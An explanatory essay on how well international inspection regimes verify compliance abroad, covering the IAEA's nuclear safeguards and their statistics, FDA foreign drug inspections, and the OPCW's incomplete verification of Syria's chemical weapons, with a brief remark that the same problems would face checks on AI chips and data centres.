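# How effective international inspection regimes are at verifying compliance abroad

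## What is an international inspection regime, and when does it work?

An international inspection regime is a standing system of rules, access rights and inspectors for checking compliance in a place that the inspecting party does not govern. Nuclear inspectors checking a foreign reactor's fuel records work under one, as does an American drug inspector in an Indian factory. The host government, meaning the government of the country where the site is, keeps control of the police, the courts and the border, so inspectors can work there only with its consent.

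Before international inspection regimes existed, governments relied on their diplomats to watch whether a treaty partner complied with the treaty. Lang (1995), himself an ambassador, rates that method low in *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations* because a diplomat can learn little without the host's cooperation. He traces standing bodies back to the Rhine Commission of 1804 and a sugar agreement of 1902. Inspection regimes now cover weapons, medicines, aircraft, ships and company accounts. Their record matters for anyone who wants to check AI chips, data centres or AI developers in another country, because those checks would face the same problems.

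### The legal basis of access

A government can make rules about conduct abroad much more freely than it can check that conduct on the spot. According to *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), it needs only a sufficient connection to the foreign conduct to make such rules. In 2002, for example, after the Enron scandal, the US Congress extended new accounting standards to non-US firms. But a state cannot lawfully enforce its rules on foreign soil without the host state's consent. This principle comes from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Kamminga counts police investigations and even the serving of court papers as enforcement, and an official who enters a foreign factory and demands its records is doing much the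 same thing.

A state can consent to inspections by treaty, agreeing in advance to admit inspectors. It usually keeps the right to withdraw that consent, which Lang notes a government may do if it feels that its supreme interests are under threat.

Consent to inspection can also be a condition of market access. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) explains that under US law a drug counts as adulterated if the owner of the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection. American officials do not force their way in; the firm admits them because it would otherwise lose its American customers. The host government may still refuse, even if the firm consents. Separate FDA guidance on imported food covers refusals by either the foreign government or the foreign plant, and either may lead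 the agency to turn the food away. A government can also forbid its firms to cooperate. Kamminga describes "blocking statutes", such as a British act of 1980 and a European regulation of 1996, which prohibit compliance with foreign measures that the lawmakers consider overreaching.

The third route is a contract that gives a buyer the right to audit its supplier. The auditor enters as a private visitor with no public authority.

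### Five types of regime

States sometimes create a treaty inspectorate, an international body that checks on all of them. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses a system called safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

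A national regulator may instead send its own staff abroad. The FDA inspects foreign plants that make drugs for American patients. In fiscal year 2023, it carried out 621 inspections abroad and 444 at home, according to *Drug Safety* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

Some regimes audit governments against a common standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, examines whether a country's aviation authority can license and supervise its own industry. It assesses airlines only indirectly.

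When a foreign ship enters a port, the port state's officers may board it, check it against international safety and pollution rules, and hold it until the owner repairs serious faults. These inspections only marginally fit the definition of an international inspection regime, because the officers work in their own country and only the ship is under another government's authority.

Private auditors certify firms, usually for a fee. A clothing brand might require its suppliers to hold a certificate on working conditions, and each supplier then hires an auditing company to visit its factory and issue one.

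### What inspectors check, and where

Most inspections start from a declaration, the inspected party's own account of its sites, stocks or activities. The IAEA bases safeguards on assessing whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Inspectors test correctness mostly by visiting the listed locations. Completeness is harder to test because they must search for things nobody has pointed them to, including undeclared sites, which are relevant locations missing from the declaration.

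GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022) reports that some plants on the FDA's list of foreign drug plants had closed or had never made drugs for the American market. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, about 40 percent of the inspections assigned to the FDA's China office were for plants the agency had no reason to visit. Staff there began calling newly registered firms to confirm their details, and in 2019 the share was below 10 percent.

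Telephone calls don't reach firms that are missing from the list. For example, a Chinese company may sell an ingredient to a German manufacturer, which ships the finished over-the-counter medicine to the United States. The Chinese company must register with the FDA but may not know this. FDA officials told GAO they believed the number of such unregistered plants was substantial, based on those that inspectors had come across during other visits.

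Routine inspections cover what the party has declared. They may be scheduled or unannounced, and the inspectors' rights are narrow. The IAEA explains that under the standard nuclear agreements, routine access extends only to the points through which nuclear material should flow. Some arms control treaties begin with a baseline inspection. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, defines this as an inspection that establishes a benchmark inventory or the condition of a facility.

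A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site in a state, requested by another state that suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for them. Lang explains that a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. However, the inspected state makes the final decision on the inspection's perimeter and may shield sensitive installations. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe contained a weaker version. It capped challenge inspections at 15 percent of a state's quota for declared sites in the early phases and 23 percent in the last, and a state could refuse one if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held none of the equipment the treaty limited.

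How well an inspection regime works depends a good deal on the host government's capacity and willingness. Capacity means having the staff, laws, money and skill to enforce rules on its territory and support inspections. Willingness is its readiness to admit inspectors and act on what they find. Lang stresses that a state may break a rule without ill will, because it lacks funds or technical knowledge, and that help is then a better response than punishment. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, allows a state to report that it cannot comply.

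An inspector who finds gaps in a country's records needs to know what caused them. Training can fix poor record-keeping, but it won't help if the government is hiding a nuclear facility. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA offers a good deal of training to national safeguards staff.

### Three meanings of "effective"

People may mean any of three things when they call an inspection regime effective. The first is that inspectors detect violations, which is measured by the detection probability, the chance that an inspection finds a violation if there is one. The second is that the regime changes behaviour, so that governments or firms keep a rule they would otherwise break. The third is that it gives other parties justified confidence about what is going on.

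The institutions tend not to separate these purposes. The IAEA describes safeguards as a confidence-building measure, an early warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by other states. Lang sees the main purpose of verification as building confidence by preventing and discouraging breaches. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes the end product of the nuclear safeguards cycle as "credible assurances" to other countries. The word "credible" matters because a careless inspectorate can also create confidence.

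A hypothetical case shows how much the meanings can differ. A hundred factories in one country have promised not to dump a solvent into a river, and inspectors from the country downstream visit each factory once a year.

Suppose 20 factories dump waste and inspectors catch 18 of them. The fine is lower than the cost of proper disposal, so the same 20 dump again the next year. The inspectors are excellent at detecting violations, but the factories' behaviour hasn't changed, so nobody downstream can be confident that the rule is being followed.

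Now suppose the inspectors' test kits do not work, but the factory owners do not know this and stop dumping because they fear the visits. The inspections have changed the owners' behaviour, even though the inspectors could not have caught anyone. A neighbour who learned about the kits would have no reason to trust the clean reports, even though they are true.

Finally, suppose the inspectors have good kits and no factory ever meant to dump. The inspectors catch nobody and change nobody's conduct, but the people downstream have good grounds to believe the water is clean.

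How much a clean report should reassure a neighbouring country depends on how likely the inspectors are to detect a violation. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a given factory dumps, and the inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they detect dumping 90 percent of the time when it occurs, a clean report lowers that chance to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 percent. If they detect it only 10 percent of the time, a clean report barely lowers the chance, to about 18 percent.

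### From access to consequence

A violation leaves the violator worse off only if inspectors have access, they detect the violation, someone with authority makes a formal finding, and a consequence follows. Lang similarly distinguishes between establishing the facts, assessing them in law and reacting to a breach. He would exclude the reaction from the term "verification" because it raises such different problems.

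Disputes over details can block access. The parties have to agree which buildings inspectors may enter and how soon after notice the host must let them in. Lang expects a whole inspection system to collapse if the parties leave these questions open until the inspectors arrive.

The formal finding of a violation deserves more attention than it gets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report facts, including how much access the host gave them, and the Executive Council then decides whether there was a violation. The consultative group under the conventional forces treaty needed consensus, so a single objection could block a decision. Lang doubts that a state or its friends will readily admit a failure to comply, and he expects the assessment to turn into a negotiation.

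National regulators have a similar problem. GAO says it found in 1998 that most FDA inspections of foreign plants identified deficiencies (recorded failures to meet the standard) that needed correction. The FDA often downgraded the results during internal review, which made it less likely to return and check that the problems had been fixed.

The consequences of noncompliance range from losing trade or technology to being referred to the UN Security Council. Lang thinks powerful states are likely to face lighter ones.

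The chance that a violator is penalized is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors gain access 90 percent of the time, that with access they detect the violation 80 percent of the time, that detection leads to a formal finding 70 percent of the time, and that a finding leads to a real penalty half the time. The violator then faces a penalty with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25 percent. Better instruments that raise detection to 90 percent would increase this to only 28 percent, while raising the chance of a penalty after a finding to 90 percent would increase it to 45 percent. A government that spends its whole budget on detection could easily be neglecting a step where improvement would help more.

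Under American law, a drug counts as adulterated if the plant that makes it refuses access to FDA inspectors, so the FDA does not have to prove that anything was wrong inside.

### Why a count of violations settles little

The easiest figure to get from an inspectorate is the number of violations it found. On average, that number equals the number of inspections, times the share of inspected sites in violation, times the probability of detecting a violation. In the example of the hundred factories, inspectors would report four violations if 40 factories dump and they detect 10 percent of cases, or if five dump and they detect 80 percent. A reader who sees only the annual report therefore cannot tell whether the river is heavily polluted or fairly clean.

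The number of violations found can change simply because the number of inspections does. According to GAO, the FDA carried out three foreign drug inspections from March to 1 October 2020, during the pandemic, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the two previous years. The number of violations found abroad had to fall sharply too, regardless of conditions in the plants. The FDA also chooses plants for its regular inspections partly by risk, so the failure rate among the plants it visits is not the rate among all plants. And because it generally announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks in advance, some firms may have had time to fix or hide problems.

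A plant can have no recorded violations because nobody has inspected it. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008) reports that in 2008 the FDA learned that contaminated doses of a common blood thinner came from a Chinese plant it had never inspected.

A count of violations found can't be interpreted without a separate estimate of how many there were to find. An inspectorate can get this estimate by planting test violations without telling its inspectors, or by sending a more thorough team to a random sample of the same sites. Otherwise, no estimate is possible until documents and witnesses surface.

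## How does an inspection detect a violation?

Inspectors detect a violation when their own measurements contradict a declaration, or when they find something the declaration should have included. Nuclear safeguards illustrate this well because the IAEA publishes its definitions, statistical methods and yearly conclusions.

Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors working under such an agreement try to detect the removal of declared material, secret production at declared plants, and material or activities that the state never declared. Secret production could mean, for example, that an operator puts undeclared uranium into a declared reactor, leaves it there until some of it turns into plutonium, and takes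 it out.

### How much material, and how soon

Nobody can trace every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets a minimum amount to detect and a deadline for detecting it. The amount, called the significant quantity, is roughly what a state might need to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

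The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should notice that a significant quantity of material is missing. It depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. Assuming the state has already built the facilities and tested the process, the IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, and one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides. Used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

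The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older IAEA definition, under which the time available for detection should roughly match these conversion times. The usual detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, longer than the estimated conversion times for either metal or oxide. A state that had prepared everything else could therefore finish the metal components between two monthly checks, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

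### Checking the books

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear plants into accounting areas and reports to the IAEA what each one holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's ledgers and operating records. For example, a reactor's operating records show how much heat it produced, which an inspector can use to work out how much plutonium its fuel should contain. IAEA staff also match shipments from one area with receipts in another, including across borders.

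From time to time the operator measures everything in the area. Inspectors then calculate the "material unaccounted for", which is the difference between the books and the stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. If a hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If the operator measures only 104 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

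At a store of intact fuel assemblies, the difference between the nuclear material on record and the material present should be zero, because staff can count the assemblies. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA's benchmarks for this measurement uncertainty range from 0.2 percent at enrichment plants to 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants, expressed as one standard deviation, a measure of how widely results scatter.

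An error of one percent on 800 kg gives a standard deviation of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Suppose inspectors query any balance more than two standard deviations, or 16 kg, from zero. Measurement error alone would lead them to query a plant with nothing missing about 4.5 percent of the time. If the operator had diverted 8 kg, they would query the balance only about 16 percent of the time. Accounting is the foundation of safeguards, but at a large plant like this it cannot reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material.

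An operator could also remove the material in small amounts over many months. The IAEA therefore adds up the unexplained differences over successive periods to see whether they keep going in the same direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over repeated measurements, but the error from a badly calibrated scale doesn't, because it is the same each time.

An operator who steals material can record the loss and hope that inspectors take it for measurement error, or leave the records unchanged so that they still list the missing material. In the second case, the accounts balance, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the containers. The operator may replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant while the inspectors are there.

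### Seals and cameras

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other visits at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. Between visits, the IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered an item since inspectors last checked it.

Seals provide much of this record. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving evidence. The simpler kind has a unique number and surface markings, which the IAEA checks in the field or at headquarters. An electronic seal monitors a loop, often of fibre-optic cable, and logs each time someone opens or closes it. Inspectors must also examine the container and the way the seal is attached, because someone could cut into the container and leave the seal intact.

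Cameras record movements around the material, and radiation detectors can count used fuel bundles as they leave a reactor. Some of these systems send their data directly to the IAEA if the state agrees. The equipment sits for months in a building that the inspected party controls, so the IAEA encrypts the data, checks that they come from its own devices, and has specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

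If a seal breaks, inspectors can no longer be sure what is in the container, even if nobody has taken anything. They usually have to measure the contents again, which may be very hard if the container is, for example, a welded canister of used fuel. In such cases the IAEA normally applies two surveillance or sealing measures instead of one. It can also use a system to notify the operator, before the canister is welded shut, that all the necessary data have arrived and match the declaration.

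### Measuring a random sample

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything in a large store, so they measure a random sample. The sample size depends on how many items a thief would have to tamper with to steal a significant quantity.

Suppose a store has 1,000 drums of highly enriched uranium, each holding 2.5 kg of uranium-235. To obtain 25 kg, the operator must empty 10 drums. If inspectors check n drums out of N at random, any one emptied drum escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All r emptied drums must escape for the theft to go unnoticed, so the detection probability is approximately

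1 − (1 − n/N)^r

Checking 259 of the 1,000 drums therefore gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.741^10, or about 95 percent. The IAEA uses the same formula in reverse. It chooses the detection probability it wants, calculates how many items the operator would have to falsify, and works out how many to check. For a store of 1,000 drums, the results are:

| Falsified drums | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
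|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 950 |
| 10 | 67 | 206 | 259 |
| 100 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

When 10 drums are empty, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 95 percent takes almost four times as many checks. A larger store also requires more checks. If the store held 10,000 drums and the operator emptied 10, inspectors would have to check 2,589 drums for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty one. The same arithmetic applies to any list of items, including exported AI chips.

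The bottom row of the table suggests that tampering with many drums is risky for an operator, but the shortage in each drum can then be smaller and harder to detect. For example, the operator could obtain the same 25 kg by taking a tenth of the contents of each of 100 drums. A sample of 30 would very probably include one of these drums, but the inspectors' instrument would have to detect that it is only 90 percent full. If it does so half the time, the detection probability falls from 95 to about 78 percent. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among several methods, some of which find empty containers while others can detect small shortages.

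The calculation also assumes that the operator can't predict which drums the inspectors will choose, or swap in a full drum once they have chosen. If inspectors always start with the row nearest the door, the operator will empty drums at the back, and the formula won't apply.

A more serious limitation is that N counts only the drums on the list. If the operator keeps 10 more in an undeclared warehouse, the sample cannot include them, so inspectors could measure all 1,000 declared drums, find every one full, and still miss the violation. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) describes how Iraq enriched uranium through a secret parallel programme before 1991 while inspectors monitored only its declared facilities.

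### Traces and satellite images

To find undeclared activities, inspectors need evidence that does not depend on the state's list, such as environmental samples. An inspector wipes a piece of very clean cotton over equipment or a wall, and a laboratory checks it for traces of uranium and plutonium. Analysts can pick out single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure the isotopes they contain. The traces may come from past work as well as current work, so removing the material before the inspectors arrive may not hide the activity.

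Suppose a state declares that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, but the laboratory finds particles enriched to 60 percent on cotton swipes taken from the pipes. Either the plant has made material it did not declare, or the particles came from elsewhere, perhaps on second-hand equipment or an inspector's sleeve. To reduce the risk of contaminating samples themselves, inspectors use sampling kits packed in a clean room and work in pairs, so that only one person touches the cotton. They can also swipe their own hands and clothes before they go in. On its first visits, the IAEA establishes a baseline for each location and compares later samples with it.

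Satellite images cover places that inspectors have not visited, from which laboratories have no samples to analyse. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Analysts can compare a declared site with the state's description of it and look for new buildings, roads or power lines elsewhere. But an image shows only the outside of a building, not the machines inside. Inspectors can ask about a suspicious building, but they still need the legal right to visit it.

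### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to improve its ability to check whether declarations were complete. Existing agreements allowed some of the measures, but others needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt on top of their safeguards agreements.

A state with a protocol must declare more. Ordinary safeguards procedures do not apply to uranium mining or ore processing, but the protocol requires the state to report its uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore. It must also report certain raw materials, nuclear waste, and material exempt from normal safeguards. These reports make it harder to supply a secret programme. If a mine produces more uranium than the fuel plants could have used, the IAEA can ask where the rest went.

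The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places than they can visit on routine inspections, and lets them take environmental samples at locations the IAEA specifies. The IAEA's board must first approve any sampling over a wide area to look for traces when nobody knows where a plant might be.

These extra rights are useful only if the IAEA has some idea of where to look, so it maps the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb. For example, the state could divert used fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant, and turn it into metal at an undeclared workshop. The IAEA considers what the state could technically do, without judging what it intends.

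The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency uses these maps to allocate its effort. Its staff estimate how long each path would take, from "near term" (two years or less) to "long term" (five years or more). The agency sets higher detection goals and does more verification for paths that are short or involve sensitive material. For steps at undeclared places, it depends on complementary access and on analysis at headquarters.

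When a violation takes several steps, inspectors have several chances to detect it. Suppose the IAEA has a 50 percent chance of noticing the diversion of the used fuel, a 20 percent chance of noticing the secret extraction and a 10 percent chance of noticing the workshop. If these chances are independent, the state avoids detection with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 percent, so the IAEA has a 64 percent chance of detecting at least one step. A state with its own undeclared uranium can skip the first step, which lowers the chance of detection to 28 percent.

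### Two different conclusions

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state where it can. The narrower conclusion is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, while the "broader conclusion" is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency has found no sign of diversion, of secret production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It first did so in 1999.

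The IAEA's own figures cover 2024. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report, summarises the agency's latest statement, which covers 2025. The EU (2026) gave the IAEA's board the same numbers for states with both agreements.

| States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under safeguards | 190 | 190 |
| With both agreements | 137 | 138 |
| Of these, broader conclusion | 75 | 75 |
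| Of these, conclusion on declared material only | 61 | 63 |
| No conclusion because of an outdated protocol | 15 | 11 |

In 2025, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion, that nothing was hidden, for only 54 percent of the states that had given it the fullest legal powers. It was still evaluating the other 63, without accusing them of a violation. The EU noted that Ukraine again missed the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material, and that the IAEA found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. In Iran, by contrast, the agency could not reach even the narrower conclusion for material at several facilities that year.

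The last row of the table covers states with little or no nuclear material, which could sign a simplified arrangement called a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended the state's duty to send a first report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify there. In 2005 the board decided that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that still have the original version, which seems right because it would have almost nothing to base them on.

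The two conclusions rest on different kinds of evidence. For declared material, the IAEA can calculate a detection probability from the number of items, the size of the sample and the quality of the instruments. Nobody can do this for undeclared material, because there is no list to sample from. Other states therefore have to judge how much a finding of "no indication" of a hidden plant should reassure them.

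Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, inspectors can do less at some declared facilities, on the grounds that a state without a hidden processing plant has little use for diverted material. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its revised planning method to 45 states with the broader conclusion, and for almost all of them the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. This is a sensible use of a limited budget if the conclusion is correct. But if it is wrong, inspectors are also doing less to check declared material that the state could be feeding into its hidden plant.

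### Why an anomaly opens an inquiry

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is good. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 sites and 1 in 100 is in violation. The test detects 90 percent of violations and gives a false alarm at 5 percent of compliant sites. The 100 violating sites produce 90 alarms, and the 9,900 compliant sites produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are real.

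A false alarm rate of 5 percent is close to the 4.5 percent that results from querying every material balance more than two standard deviations from zero. If the IAEA queried only balances more than three standard deviations from zero, the rate would fall to about 0.3 percent. But in the reprocessing plant described earlier, the IAEA would then ignore any difference below 24 kg, and its chance of detecting a loss of 16 kg, enough plutonium for two bombs, would fall from 50 to 16 percent.

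A better solution is to keep the sensitive test and follow up on its alarms. If inspectors run a second, independent test that is just as accurate at the 585 sites, about 81 of the violators and 25 of the honest sites will fail again, so about 77 percent of the sites that fail both tests will be violators. The second test will also clear about nine violators that the first had caught, so inspectors may want to keep monitoring sites that fail only once.

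The second test has to be independent, or it may repeat the first one's mistake. If a contaminated sampling kit caused the alarm, sending the same sample to another laboratory will only detect the same contamination. Inspectors would have to go back with a new kit. A miscalibrated scale will give the same wrong weight however often they use it, so they need a different instrument or a standard of known weight.

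How inspectors should interpret an alarm also depends on what they already know about the site. If they had chosen the sites because of intelligence reports or odd purchases, and 1 in 5 was in violation, about 82 percent of the alarms from the first test would be real. The same laboratory result is therefore more likely to indicate a real violation at a site that was already under suspicion. This is one reason the IAEA evaluates all its information about a state together.

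Inspectors first consider innocent explanations, such as a clerk entering a shipment twice or a worker breaking a seal in an emergency. They can check the records, ask the operator and measure the material again. According to the IAEA's glossary, an anomaly from a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself. If a laboratory result conflicts with what the state declared, the agency raises it with the state.

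This approach depends on the state's cooperation. Inspectors can remeasure a drum only if the operator lets them reach it, and they can check a claim about second-hand equipment only if someone shows them the equipment and the papers. If the state refuses, the anomaly remains unexplained, and the refusal is also evidence, though less conclusive than an empty drum.

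## How much have inspectors missed?

Inspectors who fail to find a hidden weapon may still warn that something is unaccounted for, or they may report that all is well. The second mistake is worse because other governments then stop worrying. Usually nobody can tell whether inspectors made either mistake. In a few countries, though, a war, a new government or a confession later revealed what had been there.

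### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they hold, and to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals with military uses. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks both kinds of declaration. Its inspectors count declared weapons and confirm that the state has destroyed them.

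For industry, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that factories use in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The OPCW also inspects plants that make other organic chemicals in large amounts, because some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

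A state gets at least 48 hours' notice before an inspection of a Schedule 2 plant, and at least five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its production records with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They sometimes take samples. They can set their analytical instrument to report only matches with a library of weapons-related chemicals, to protect the company's trade secrets.

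The OPCW has usually planned about 240 industry inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they visit riskier plants much more often. These visits would not take them to a military workshop that the state had not declared.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped remove and destroy the chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of every production facility on Syria's list.

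The OPCW's inspectors never confirmed that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme was complete. If they had checked only what Syria declared, their work would have looked like a complete success. Over 12 years, they found "numerous gaps, discrepancies, and inconsistencies" in the declaration, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They opened 26 formal questions about it and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions.

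The attacks also continued. Army Times cites earlier findings that jets dropped sarin and chlorine on Ltamenah in March 2017 and sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April. Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. Chlorine was a different problem, because water treatment plants need it and the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules don't list it. Inspectors could have accounted for every declared weapon without preventing a chlorine attack.

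Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The figures that have come out since then are easy to confuse:

| Sites in Syria | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by Assad's government | 26 | 2013 onwards |
| Further sites possibly linked to chemical weapons | more than 100 | May 2026 |
| Visited since March 2025, declared or suspected | more than 20 | May 2026 |
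| Visited sites that Syria may have had to declare | at least 4 | May 2026 |
| Facilities that Syria added to its declaration | 3 | June 2026 |

The hundred-odd further sites are only suspected, and some may turn out to be nothing. Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* (2026) notes that four of the first 19 locations the teams visited were already on Syria's list. That leaves perhaps 16 or more suspected sites visited by May 2026, at least four of which may have belonged in the declaration. At the same rate, a hundred suspected sites would include about 25 that should have been declared. This estimate is very crude, since inspectors presumably went first to the places that were both promising and safe to reach.

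The largest confirmed find came in May 2026, when a team visited several high-priority undeclared locations on the northern coast and in central Syria. The OPCW reported dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria's envoy put the find at more than 70 munitions plus raw ingredients for sarin, though Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that this count is Syria's own.

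Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which Defence24 reports were unfilled. Inspectors have also found two chemical warfare agents in samples from decaying buried barrels.

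The search continued into the autumn. In October the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said the most urgent priority was to assess the sites of greatest proliferation concern (Hindustan Times, *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*). In early November a team identified what may be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency also reported that a Syrian minister announced on 23 November that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). This is the government's account. As Ibrahim reports Dallafior's speech the next day, she mentioned the bombs and the equipment but not a missile.

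Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had compromised itself long ago and that others should examine its findings carefully. Although the new Syrian government benefits from blaming Assad, the inspectors saw the munitions themselves, and the OPCW had been calling Syria's declaration incomplete for a decade before this government existed.

So the inspectors missed the weapons but did not wrongly report that Syria had none. They lacked access. Army Times notes that many of the sites they have visited since March 2025 were inaccessible under Assad. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) credits the original operation with removing the vast majority of the arsenal. The hidden remainder may turn out to be small by weight, but the government still had enough sarin for the attacks of 2017.

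The full amount that inspectors missed in Syria may never be known. Israel bombed suspected weapons stores after Assad fell, and Syria's foreign minister says the old government hid or destroyed records. The Syrian army is also investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site in the Aleppo area. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration was possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

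### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, which the suspected state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands. It can then take up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let inspectors inside, during which the two sides may negotiate over the perimeter. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime, which would make it hard to drive away a hundred bombs, but staff at a small laboratory could still do a lot of cleaning in those four and a half days.

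A request for an inspection is also a public accusation, and it may backfire. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that another state is hiding weapons at a certain base. It thinks inspectors would have a 30 percent chance of finding them, because the state might move them or the tip might name the wrong building. The inspectors would find nothing about three times out of four (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76). After a clean report, the accuser should still be 74 percent sure that the weapons exist, but most other countries would treat the suspect as cleared.

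The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the Executive Council decides the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. The suspect may respond by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases.

Governments have raised suspicions in other ways, such as private consultations. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, but it asked the OPCW to test samples in England rather than inspect a Russian laboratory. The OPCW also set up special teams to question Syria's declaration and investigate attacks there.

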